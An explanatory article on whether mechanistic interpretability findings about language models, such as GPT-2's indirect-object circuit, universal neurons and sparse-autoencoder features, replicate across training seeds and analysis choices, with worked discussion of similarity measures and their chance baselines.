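# At What Level of Detail Do Mechanistic Claims About Language Models Replicate?

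## What is a mechanistic claim, and what would it take to replicate one?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains the behaviour of a neural network by examining the computations inside it. Most of the work concerns language models, which predict how a text continues. Engineers choose how such a model learns, but they do not write the steps it uses to make a prediction. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the predictions are good. Researchers then have to work out what procedure those weights implement.

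A mechanistic claim is a statement that a named part of a model, or an arrangement of parts, produces a given behaviour. The claim's level, or granularity, is the size of that unit, which can range from one neuron to the whole model. To replicate a claim is to reach it again after changing the training run that made the model, the method of analysis, or the data. Whether claims about large units survive these changes better than claims about small ones, as one might expect, depends on what is changed and on what counts as reaching the same claim.

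### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, at each token's position. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each of the two computes an update and adds it to the vector. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the vector after layer $\ell$ is therefore a sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write in essence as

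$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ encodes the input token. This running sum is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so a late layer can use what an early layer put there, and a researcher can ask how much each component contributed.

An attention module has several attention heads that work in parallel and move information between token positions. At each position, a head computes a query, compares it with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. The head "attends to" the positions with large weights. It then takes information from those positions, transforms it and adds it to the residual stream at the current position. Where a head attends and what it writes are separate properties, controlled by different learned parameters.

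The MLP works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a wider hidden layer, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and projects the result back. Each entry of the hidden layer is a neuron. Single neurons are often hard to use in explanations because they respond to several unrelated concepts, so many researchers look instead for meaningful directions in the space of a model's activations (the values its components compute on a given input). A common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained to rewrite those activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, where each entry is called a feature. Features in this sense come from a separate training run, unlike heads and neurons, which are parts of the model itself.

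### A worked example: indirect object identification

The sensible next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, predicts this word. The model scores the right name above the wrong one on 99.3% of such prompts. The paper measures the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one, and finds an average of 3.56.

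A head that attends to "Mary" need not matter to the answer, so researchers intervene. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, an average or a value from another input, to see what the model loses. Activation patching is the version that uses another input: the researcher runs the model on an altered prompt, takes one component's output from that run, and inserts it into the run on the original prompt. Wang and colleagues altered their prompts by putting in three unrelated names, which kept the grammar and removed the clue that one name occurs twice. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the resulting importance score of a component $e$ as

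$$S(e, x, x_{\text{corr}}) = \mathbb{E}[Y(x, M_e(x_{\text{corr}}))] - \mathbb{E}[Y(x, M_e(x))]$$

Here $x$ is the original prompt, $x_{\text{corr}}$ is the altered prompt, $M_e$ is the component's output on either prompt, and $Y$ is the quantity being measured, such as the logit difference. A strongly negative score means the component carried information the model needed.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using a refinement called path patching, which alters only the route from one head to a chosen destination. They found three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, that directly push the prediction towards "Mary", and called them name mover heads. (Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.) Four heads in layers 7 and 8 attend to the second "John" and change the name movers' queries so that the name movers attend less to "John". Heads in still earlier layers detect the repetition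 and pass that information to these four heads.

Adding some less central groups gives a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. A circuit is a subset of a model's components, with the connections (edges) between them, that researchers consider responsible for a behaviour. When Wang and colleagues ablated the heads outside this circuit, the model kept 87% of its original logit difference.

### One finding at six levels

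The discovery of the name movers supports statements at very different levels of detail. For each statement, the right-hand column gives an observation in a retrained GPT-2 small that would contradict it.

| Level | The finding | What would contradict it after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| This head | Head 9.9 copies the remaining name to the output | Head 9.9 does something else |
| A head in this layer | Some head in layer 9 copies the name | No head in layer 9 does |
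| The late layers | Some head in layers 8 to 11 copies the name | Only earlier heads do |
| A kind of head, anywhere | Some head in the model copies the name | MLPs do all the copying |
| An arrangement of heads | Earlier heads steer the copying head away from the repeated name | The copying head picks the name without such help |
| The whole model | The model finds the repeated name, suppresses it and copies the other | The model merely avoids whichever name came last |

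From "this head" down to "a kind of head, anywhere", each statement follows from the one above it. If head 9.9 copies names in the retrained model, then some head in layer 9 does, and so does some head in the late layers. Within that chain, a coarser claim replicates at least as often as a finer one, whatever models are like, and part of its advantage is simply that GPT-2 small has 144 heads but only 12 layers. The statements about the arrangement and the whole model don't follow from the ones above them, because they drop the location but add a claim about how the model selects the name. A retrained model could have a working name mover in layer 9 and still select "Mary" by a cruder rule, so the algorithm won't necessarily replicate better than the head.

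The same study also contains finer claims, such as the edge from head 8.6 to the query of head 9.9. Wang and colleagues made no claims about neurons because they confined the circuit to attention heads. MLPs still matter for the task, since the model fails when all those after the first layer are ablated.

### Changing the training, the estimator or the data

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguished a trained artifact, which is one set of weights, from the procedure that produced it, which includes the architecture, the training data, the method for setting the starting weights and the loss function. An experiment on a single model supports conclusions about the artifact, so the circuit of 26 heads is a finding about an artifact. To support conclusions about the procedure, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained BERT, an earlier Google language model, 25 times.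 In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues did the same for the open Pythia models, bringing the total to ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

The estimator is the procedure that scores how much each part matters, including the kind of ablation and the metric. Changing it can change which parts appear to matter, even if the model's weights stay the same. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. That small drop suggests the name movers hardly matter, whereas path patching identifies them as the main direct route to the right answer. Méloux and colleagues write the general relationship as $C = \mathcal{A}(\{\hat S(e)\}, \Lambda)$, where a selection rule $\mathcal{A}$, with settings $\Lambda$ such as a cut-off, takes the estimated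 scores of all components and returns the circuit $C$. The circuit thus depends on the pipeline as well as the model, and a small change in scores near the cut-off can add or remove parts.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) distinguish two ways of changing the data, drawing a fresh batch of prompts of the same kind and rephrasing the prompts. The discovered circuit shifts in both cases. A shift after a fresh batch is a sign of a noisy estimate, but they attribute the shift after rephrasing to the model itself, which tends to use different circuits for different prompt templates. An analysis that is reliable on one template may therefore describe only that template.

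Only retraining can test whether other models share the mechanism, because changing the estimator or the data used in the analysis still tests only the original model. But comparing two trained models requires analyzing both, so noise in the analysis also affects the comparison. The models can seem to differ even when analyzing either one twice would have produced as large a difference.

### Three kinds of seed

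Papers often report that a result holds "across seeds". A seed is a number that starts a random number generator, so the meaning of the phrase depends on what the generator randomized.

A training seed sets a language model's starting weights and, in some studies, the order of its training data. In the runs of van der Wal and colleagues, it sets both, and it also changes the content of the training sequences because the software shuffles documents before packing them together. A tool seed controls the randomness in training an analysis tool on a fixed model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the autoencoder's starting weights and obtained different sets of features. A sampling seed determines which prompts the analysis uses, with the model and tool fixed.

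Rerunning the same calculation can be mistaken for replication. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) searched Pythia-410M for heads that respond to how often two symbols occur in a prompt, using five "execution seeds". For three of four ways of ordering the symbols, they found identical heads every time, but the weights and prompts were fixed, so each run repeated the same calculation. They note that this does not test new prompts. In the fourth condition, where the order was random, the two least similar of three documented runs found nine heads between them, five of which appeared in both.

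The random seed controls different things in different papers. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), it sets both the autoencoder's starting weights and the data samples, so comparing results across seeds cannot separate their effects. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), it picks the random heads to ablate as a control group.

Separating the sources of error takes little more than planning. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) trained five autoencoders on one frozen model with identical data and estimated each source of error separately. In one comparison, the tool seed contributed a standard error of 0.0038 and the choice of documents 0.0018, so resampling the documents alone would have missed the larger part of the uncertainty. None of these experiments with tool seeds, sampling seeds or random controls involved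 retraining the language model, so they cannot show that a second model would contain the same heads or features.

### Why an index means nothing in a retrained model

Suppose someone trains GPT-2 small again with a new training seed and inspects head 9.9. There is no reason to expect a name mover there. An attention module adds up the outputs of its heads, and the order of a sum does not matter. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, spell this out: if one reorders the heads and moves each head's four weight matrices together, the module computes exactly the same function. The same goes for neurons. For an MLP with input weights $W_1$, biases $b_1$ and output weights $W_2$, and any reordering $P$,

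$$W_1' = W_1 P, \qquad b_1' = b_1 P, \qquad W_2' = P^{\top} W_2$$

leaves the output unchanged. This is permutation symmetry. Twelve heads allow about 479 million orderings in every layer of GPT-2 small, all equivalent.

The symmetry also holds in training. The starting weights of all twelve slots come from the same random distribution, and the training rule treats the slots alike, so a role that develops in layer 9 is equally likely to end up in any of them. Even if every retrained model had exactly one name mover in layer 9, it would be at index 9 in only about one in twelve models. Directions in the residual stream are not fixed either. Li and Shen show that, once the normalisation steps are in a standard form, rotating the entire stream does not change what the model computes, provided that the weights that read from it and write to it are rotated too.

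The order of layers matters, unlike the order of heads within a layer, because layer 9 operates on layer 8's output. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, gives the example of an imaginary paper that reports two "noun phrase heads", heads 1 and 2 of layer 4 in the smallest Pythia model. The head numbers cannot carry over to another model, though the layer might.

A claim about head 9.9 can therefore apply to another model only in the form "there is a head like 9.9", and "like" needs a criterion. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five candidates: the components do the same job, sit at a similar depth, emerge at a similar point in training, connect to other components in similar ways, or occupy a similar region of weight space. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*,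 use a criterion that can be computed for every head. They compare a head's attention weights on a set of prompts with those of each head in the same layer of a retrained model, and keep the best match, whatever its index.

Matching heads by attention alone also does not compare what they write. In GPT-2 small, heads 10.0 and 10.7 are in the same layer and both attend to the names, but 10.0 raises the score of the name it attends to and 10.7 lowers it. This method could therefore pair a copying head in one model with a suppressing head in another and count the pair as stable.

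Wang and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in a first look at GPT-2 medium, a larger model. A small set of heads again directly influenced the output, but not all of them attended to the two names. The finding carried over if judged by direct influence, but only partly if judged by attention.

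## How is agreement measured, and what counts as better than chance?

Researchers have to express similarity as a number before they can say that a retrained model has "a head like 9.9". They use different measures at different levels of detail. For example, they correlate the activations of neurons but count the edges that two circuits share. Even unrelated parts get some score, which ranges from almost zero to more than one half depending on the measure. A score of 0.5 can therefore be strong evidence of agreement at one level and no evidence at another.

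### Neurons

For neurons, the usual test is whether two of them are active on the same text. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, ran retrained GPT-2 models on 100 million tokens and computed the Pearson correlation between neuron $i$ in one model and neuron $j$ in another:

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(v^i - \mu_i)(v^j - \mu_j)\right]}{\sigma_i \sigma_j}$$

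Here $v^i$ is the neuron's activation, $\mu_i$ its mean and $\sigma_i$ its standard deviation. A correlation of 1 means the two activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relation. Neuron numbers do not correspond between models, so Gurnee and colleagues compare each neuron with every neuron in the other model and keep the highest correlation, $\max_j \rho_{ij}$.

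Matching each neuron to its most correlated counterpart inflates the agreement score. GPT-2 medium has 98,304 neurons, so a neuron is likely to have a partial lookalike somewhere in a second copy of the model. This is largely because all neurons process the same text and share its regularities. If activations were pure noise, even the best of 98,304 correlations would stay below 0.001 over 100 million independent tokens. The baseline must therefore reflect the shared regularities, so Gurnee and colleagues subtract the best correlation that random mixtures of a layer's neurons achieve. They count a neuron as universal if its correlation exceeds this baseline by 0.5, but concede that there is "no principled threshold". A high correlation also shows only that two neurons respond to the same inputs, and they may still write different things to the residual stream.

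### Features

A sparse autoencoder's feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which is what it adds to the reconstruction. To compare features, researchers usually take the cosine similarity of these vectors,

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Each feature then needs a partner in the other dictionary. Nearest-neighbour matching gives it the most similar one, even if other features have the same partner. One-to-one matching uses the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest total similarity in which nobody's partner appears twice.

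Suppose the first dictionary has features $A_1$ and $A_2$, and the second has $B_1$ and $B_2$, with these cosines:

| | $B_1$ | $B_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $A_1$ | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| $A_2$ | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both $A_1$ and $A_2$ with $B_1$, and with a cut-off of 0.7 both count as shared. One-to-one matching pairs $A_1$ with $B_1$ and $A_2$ with $B_2$, because this gives a total similarity of 1.1 against 0.9 for the alternative, and only $A_1$ passes the cut-off. The two methods can disagree in this way when one dictionary splits a concept that the other keeps whole. In practice they rarely do. Paulo and Belrose found that one-to-one matching with the Hungarian algorithm paired most features with their nearest neighbours, and that the choice of method barely changed the proportion of shared features. They count a feature as shared only if the encoder and decoder matchings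 give it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

Chance is very unlikely to produce such a match. Among $N$ random directions in $d$ dimensions, the best cosine with a given vector is about $\sqrt{2 \ln N / d}$. This is 0.16 for a dictionary of 32,768 features on Pythia-160M, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. Real features are not random directions, so the true baseline is probably higher, but it would have to be much higher to explain the match. The cut-off is still a choice, although Paulo and Belrose have some support for it because the cosines form two clusters, one high and one low.

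More seriously, the method works only if both autoencoders are trained on the same model. Retraining the model can rotate the residual stream, so a feature and its true counterpart could have a cosine near zero. To compare models trained from different seeds, researchers have to align the two spaces first or compare when features are active, as they do with neurons.

### Attention heads

For heads, the best-match score of Bali and colleagues is a cosine averaged over a set of prompts $P$. Write $\mathrm{vec}\,A_i(p)$ for head $i$'s attention weights on prompt $p$, laid out as one long list, and let $j$ run over the heads in the same layer of the retrained model. The score is then

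$$s_i = \max_{j} \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \cos\left(\mathrm{vec}\,A_i(p),\ \mathrm{vec}\,A_j(p)\right)$$

This score is well above zero even for unrelated heads. Attention weights are never negative and the first token can attend only to itself, so the cosine between any two heads is positive. For example, if one head spreads its attention evenly over the current and earlier tokens and another always attends to the previous token, their cosine on a prompt of $n$ tokens is $\sqrt{H_n/n}$, where $H_n = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}$. It falls from 0.68 at 5 tokens to 0.42 at 20 and 0.30 at 50, although neither head's behaviour changes. Bali and colleagues found that measured stability drops sharply as prompts grow from 5 to 50 tokens. They attribute the drop to more variable interactions between tokens, but some of it may come from the effect of prompt length on the cosine.

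The score also depends on the number of candidates. When Bali and colleagues let a head match any head in any layer, stability rose slightly, which they attributed to the larger pool. Several heads may also share the same best match, so a layer of near-copies can score as highly stable even if the retrained layer contains only one head of that type.

The study measured how closely each head resembles the other heads in its own layer, which provides the data needed for a baseline. Heads resemble one another most in the early and late layers, where stability across training seeds is also highest. If all the heads in a layer look alike, almost any head in the same layer of a retrained model will be a good match. Subtracting the resemblance within a layer would show how much of the stability is specific to individual heads.

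### Circuits

The standard measure for circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of items two sets share divided by the number in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The index can be much lower than the fraction of edges that two circuits share. For example, two circuits of 200 edges each that share 133 of them, or two thirds, have an index of 0.5. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if the index averages above 0.8 over at least 100 resamplings of the data. Two circuits of this size would have to share about 178 edges to reach 0.8.

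The chance level follows from a short calculation. Draw two circuits of $k$ edges at random from a model with $E$ edges. Each edge of the first has a probability of $k/E$ of being in the second, so the circuits share about $k^2/E$ edges and together contain about $2k - k^2/E$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{k}{2E - k}$$

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, treating each head's query, key and value inputs separately. With that many edges, two random circuits of 200 edges share only about one edge and have an expected index of 0.003, so chance is very easy to beat. The circuits Mahale found through thousands of different analyses of the indirect object task overlapped about 45 times as much as chance, yet their mean index was only 0.14.

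The overlap expected by chance also rises with the size of the circuit and of the unit. It is 0.18 for circuits of 10,000 edges. The same formula gives 0.10 for two random sets of 26 heads from GPT-2 small's 144.

The index weights all edges equally, so two circuits can share their strong edges and still score low because their weak edges differ. It also penalises differences in size, so a circuit of 100 edges that lies inside one of 200 scores 0.5. Different edges may also carry out the same computation, as Makou, Niu and colleagues argue from experiments on a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026).

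Researchers can compare what the circuits do instead. They run each circuit alone on the same prompts and count how often both are right or both are wrong. This number needs a chance correction too. Two circuits that each get 70% of prompts right, with unrelated errors, will agree on $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of them. Cohen's kappa removes this part:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Mahale found 60% agreement between circuits, but a kappa of only 0.015. From the smallest circuits to the largest, raw agreement rose from 52% to 92%, and accuracy rose with it, from 51% to 95%. Kappa never exceeded 0.05 at any size, so the larger circuits agreed more mainly because they were more often right.

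A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how the researcher runs it. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component that is the source of a circuit edge. Makou and colleagues found that this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the circuit's edges. A claim about edges can therefore pass a test that checks only components.

### Whole layers

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole layers without matching their parts. A researcher runs the same $m$ inputs through both models and, for each model, makes an $m \times m$ table $K$ of how similar the layer's activations are for every pair of inputs. In linear CKA, each entry is the dot product of two activation vectors. After centring the tables, which removes their row and column averages, the researcher takes the cosine between them:

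$$\mathrm{CKA}(K_A, K_B) = \frac{\langle \bar K_A, \bar K_B \rangle}{\|\bar K_A\|\,\|\bar K_B\|}$$

Rotating a model's activations or scaling them all by the same factor does not change this number, so it is suitable for comparing retrained models. It does not identify any feature or head that the two layers share.

Its chance level depends on the data and the layer. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the expected value after shuffling the inputs of one model, so that the pairing is random:

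$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}] = \frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_A\,\mathrm{PR}_B}}{m - 1}$$

PR, the participation ratio, is the effective number of directions in which a layer's activations vary. If PR is 20 in both models, random pairing gives a CKA of 0.20 with 100 inputs and 0.02 with 1,024. Debiased CKA has an expected value of zero under random pairing for any layer.

A chance baseline that varies between models can reverse a conclusion. Shi and colleagues compared vision models with LLaMA-1 language models of three sizes, taking the highest CKA over all pairs of layers. The rank correlation between this score and language-model size was 0.68 before calibration against shuffled inputs and −0.85 after it, because the largest baseline had grown at least as fast as the score. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend in either direction, but calibration alone changed the sign, since the models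 were the same. With debiased CKA, calibration changed the trends by 0.06 or less.

The same problem affects a comparison between levels. Bali and colleagues conclude that the residual stream is more stable than the attention heads, but they scored the heads with best-match cosine and the stream with CKA on 100 prompts, and corrected neither for chance. Their CKA replaces the dot product with a function that decays with distance, which tends to spread similarity over more effective dimensions and so raise the baseline. The gap between the two scores therefore does not establish that the stream is more stable, though it may well be.

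CKA can also be far too low. Networks appear to store more features than they have neurons by giving the features overlapping directions, an arrangement known as superposition. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, model it as $y = Az$, where $z$ lists the strengths of $n$ features, $y$ the activations of $d$ neurons, and the matrix $A$ packs the one into the other. They assume that the features are uncorrelated and equally variable. With enough inputs, linear CKA between two such networks is then

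$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(G_A G_B)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(G_A^2)\,\mathrm{Tr}(G_B^2)}}, \qquad G = A^{\top} A$$

$G$ records how much each pair of feature directions overlaps, so CKA depends on how each network packs its features as well as on which features it has. If two networks have the same $n$ features but pack them independently at random into $d$ neurons, CKA is about $d/n$ when $n$ is much larger than $d$. With 1,000 neurons and 10,000 features, it is about 0.1. In simulations, Liu and colleagues also found that some pairs of networks sharing only some of their features scored higher than pairs sharing all of them, because the pairs with identical features packed them more tightly.

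Independent random packing is the worst case for CKA. Two training runs with the same architecture and data may pack their features in similar ways, which would lower CKA less. Liu and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on pairs of vision models. In most comparisons, one model's autoencoder features were better than its raw activations at predicting the other model's activations. However, they trained the two autoencoders together to share one set of features, which makes this result more likely. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) report in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* that superposition also lowers scores based on matching individual neurons. A low score on raw activations is therefore weak evidence that two networks have different features.

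### Worded claims

Readers of a paper usually take away a sentence, such as "the late layers do this", and two different circuits can support the same sentence. The flip rate is the probability that two defensible analyses yield different claims. Mahale converts each circuit into a claim by a fixed rule and computes

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c (n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

where $N$ is the number of analyses and $n_c$ the number that lead to claim $c$. If 60 of 100 analyses point to the early layers, 30 to the late layers and 10 to the middle, then $F = 1 - 4{,}500/9{,}900 = 0.55$.

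The maximum flip rate depends on how many claims are possible. Disagreement is greatest when the analyses divide evenly among $k$ claims, and even then two analyses agree about $1/k$ of the time. $F$ therefore cannot exceed about $1 - 1/k$, which is 0.5 for two possible claims, 0.67 for three and 0.89 for nine. The 0.55 in the example is high for three possible claims but would be moderate for nine.

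To find the chance level, which is different from the ceiling, a researcher has to put random circuits through the same rule and see how often their claims differ. The flip rate also ignores the size of a disagreement, so a change from "early" to "middle" counts as much as a change from "early" to "late".

### The same circuits at three levels

Suppose one analysis of GPT-2 small finds heads 5.1, 5.5 and 9.6, and another finds 5.2, 5.8 and 9.9. Layers 0 to 3 count as early, 4 to 7 as middle and 8 to 11 as late. The last column gives the average index for two random sets of the same size.

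| Unit | First circuit | Second circuit | Jaccard index | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 5.1, 5.5, 9.6 | 5.2, 5.8, 9.9 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Layer | 5, 9 | 5, 9 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Layer band | middle, late | middle, late | 1 | 0.56 |

The index rises from zero at head level to complete agreement at layer and band level, although the circuits being compared stay the same. Two random pairs of layers match one time in 66, so the layer-level match would be surprising if the analyses had nothing in common. The band-level match adds little evidence, because two random pairs of bands match one time in three. The zero at head level is informative only if both analyses studied the same trained model, because head numbers don't correspond between separately trained models.

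Coarse claims can also be less stable than detailed ones. Suppose a claim names the band of layers that holds most of a circuit's heads, and layer 7 is the last of the middle layers. One analysis finds heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6, which gives "middle layers", and another finds 7.3, 8.6 and 8.10, which gives "late layers". The claim changes even though the circuits share two of their three heads, for an index of 0.5, and their average depth differs by only a third of a layer. Replacing a head in layer 4 with one in layer 7 would be a much larger move but would leave the claim unchanged.

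This is consistent with the rule that a coarser claim holds whenever the finer one does, because identical circuits always give the same band. But analyses of language models mostly produce similar circuits at best, and these can give different bands. A paper that makes claims about bands should therefore also report the average depth, or check whether moving the boundaries by a layer changes the result.

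### What a fair comparison needs

Attention cosine, the Jaccard index and CKA have different chance levels and fail in different ways, so a score of 0.7 on one isn't equivalent to 0.7 on another, and ranking the scores doesn't show which level of detail is more stable. Even within a single measure, coarse claims agree more partly because there are fewer ways to disagree. In Mahale's results, a three-way claim flipped less often than a nine-way claim (0.57 against 0.73), but both rates were more than 80% of their ceilings.

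A comparison between levels should come from a single study, because different studies use different models, prompts and cut-offs. It should also apply the same change at every level. If one study finds edges unstable after resampling the prompts, and another finds layers stable after retraining the model, the results do not show which level is more stable under either change.

Scores then need correcting for chance, usually as in kappa, by subtracting the chance level and dividing by the highest possible gain over it. The choice of correction can change the conclusion. Shi and colleagues measured what fraction of an image's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model were also among the ten nearest neighbours of its caption in a language model. As the evaluation set grew from 256 images to 16,384, the median overlap fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The chance level, $10/(m-1)$ for $m$ images, fell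 faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006. The difference between the overlap and chance therefore shrank, while the ratio grew from about 2 to about 14. Readers can make either comparison when a paper reports both the raw score and the chance level.

Circuit size also has to stay fixed. When Mahale pooled circuits of all sizes, claims based on them flipped more often than claims based on random circuits (0.73 against 0.68). At fixed size, they flipped less often (0.27 against 0.42). The pooled comparison was misleading because a random circuit of 1,000 edges or more touches every head and MLP in GPT-2 small and always leads to the same claim, which made large random circuits look perfectly stable.

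A suitable design would start with one collection of circuits, reduce each from edges to heads, layers and bands, and put random circuits of the same size through the same steps. It would need many random draws, because a single draw can be atypical. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* ablated one random set of heads in Pythia 1B as a control, and the score it was tracking rose from 4% to 36%. Eight further random sets gave an average of 8%, and none exceeded 29%. In OLMo 1B, a model of similar size, the single draw was typical, but establishing that also took more draws.

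## Do single neurons recur?

Most neurons have no close counterpart in a retrained model, even when the architecture and training data stay the same. Gurnee and colleagues compared five versions of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium that differed in their training seed, and ran a similar comparison on Pythia-160M. Between 1% and 5% of neurons passed their test for recurring. They varied the seed because that is the smallest change available, so the result is a rough upper limit on how many neurons would recur after a larger change, such as new data or a new architecture.

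### The rotated baseline

The test compares a neuron's best match in another model with the best match among random mixtures of that model's neurons. Gurnee and colleagues make the mixtures by multiplying each layer's activations by a random matrix, which acts approximately as a rotation, so the layer's information survives but its individual neurons don't. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is the gap between the two matches, averaged over the other models:

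$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{m \in M} \left( \max_j \rho^{m}_{ij} - \max_j \bar\rho^{\,m}_{ij} \right)$$

Here $M$ is the set of four other models, $\rho^m_{ij}$ is the correlation with neuron $j$ of model $m$, and $\bar\rho^{\,m}_{ij}$ is the correlation with mixture $j$. If neurons were no more special than other directions, the excess would be close to zero.

In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) had an excess above the cut-off of 0.5, compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 medium, a neuron's best match in the most similar of the four models was on average only 0.05 higher than in the least similar one, and 0.11 higher for universal neurons, so an unlucky seed does not explain these low shares. A neuron with a counterpart in one retrained model tends to have one in all of them, usually at a similar depth.

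The exact percentage depends heavily on the cut-off. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the analysis on five GPT-2 small models at three points in training, using 5 million tokens. They report these shares of universal neurons:

| Training steps | Cut-off 0.4 | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
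| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Lowering the cut-off by 0.1 doubles the share, and raising it by 0.1 more than halves it. But nearly nine in ten neurons fail even the loosest version of the test.

### What the universal neurons respond to

Universal neurons are inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as one would expect of a neuron that responds to one specific thing. They also usually have large weights. The other neurons' inputs mostly follow something like a bell curve. To find out what universal neurons respond to, Gurnee and colleagues inspected many of them by hand and then wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test labels every token as having or lacking some property, such as containing a digit, and measures how much of the neuron's variance the label explains. The researchers describe the following families.

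| Family | What activates it |
|---|---|
| Unigram | One particular word or piece of a word; mostly in the first two layers |
| Alphabet | A single letter and, more weakly, tokens that begin with it; found for 18 of the 26 letters |
| Previous token | A property of the preceding token, such as containing a comma; most often in layers 4 to 6 |
| Position | The token's place in the text, whatever the content; mostly in layers 0 to 2 |
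| Syntax | Grammatical features such as negation, plurals and verb forms; at all depths |
| Semantic | Topics and kinds of text, such as medical abstracts or places in Canada |

Many of these neurons have near-duplicates in the same model. Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the start of a text. Few of the apparent duplicates have the same weights, so they may respond alike to common inputs but differently to rare ones. "The neuron for X" can therefore be a group of neurons even within a single model. Duplicates can also share a best match in another model, so the 1,253 universal neurons in GPT-2 medium need not have 1,253 different counterparts.

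### Persistence and ablation

Nandan and colleagues found that over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, rising to over 90% in the last two layers. This is stability within a single training run, where a neuron keeps its index and changes gradually. It suggests that universality is not a chance result at one checkpoint, but it adds no evidence about how many neurons recur after retraining.

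They also found that setting the outputs of universal neurons to zero raised the model's loss and shifted its predicted probabilities far more than zeroing all the non-universal neurons did. The effect was largest in the first layer. Taken literally, the result means that GPT-2 small hardly needs about 94% of its neurons. That is difficult to reconcile with evidence from the indirect object task, where the model fails if researchers ablate every MLP after the first. Universal neurons also tend to have larger weights, so zeroing one usually removes more from the residual stream. Zeroing non-universal neurons with similar weights in the same layers would show whether universal neurons matter more for any reason beyond the size of their weights.

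### Do larger models have fewer universal neurons?

The share of universal neurons in GPT-2 medium is less than a third of that in GPT-2 small, and Gurnee and colleagues suggested that such neurons may become rarer as models grow. They left the question open because they had no larger models trained from several seeds. In October 2026, Shi and colleagues objected that the excess correlation is the difference between two maxima, both of which can change with model size. Suppose a neuron in a small model has a best match of 0.80 and a baseline of 0.28, so its excess is 0.52 and it counts as universal. A similar neuron in a larger model with a best match of 0.82 and a baseline of 0.34 has an excess of 0.48 and does not count, even though its best match is slightly closer. Shi and colleagues propose using one baseline for all sizes.

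They argue by analogy with their CKA results and did not measure how the baseline grows in GPT-2. The larger number of candidates probably would not raise it enough by itself. If the mixtures' correlations followed a normal distribution with a fixed spread, going from the 36,864 neurons of GPT-2 small to the 98,304 of GPT-2 medium would raise the expected maximum by only about 5%, so the spread would have to grow too. Pythia-160M is a problem for both explanations, because it has exactly as many neurons as GPT-2 small but a share close to that of GPT-2 medium. Something other than the number of neurons must account for the gap between the two small models, which also differ in training data and dropout, among other things.

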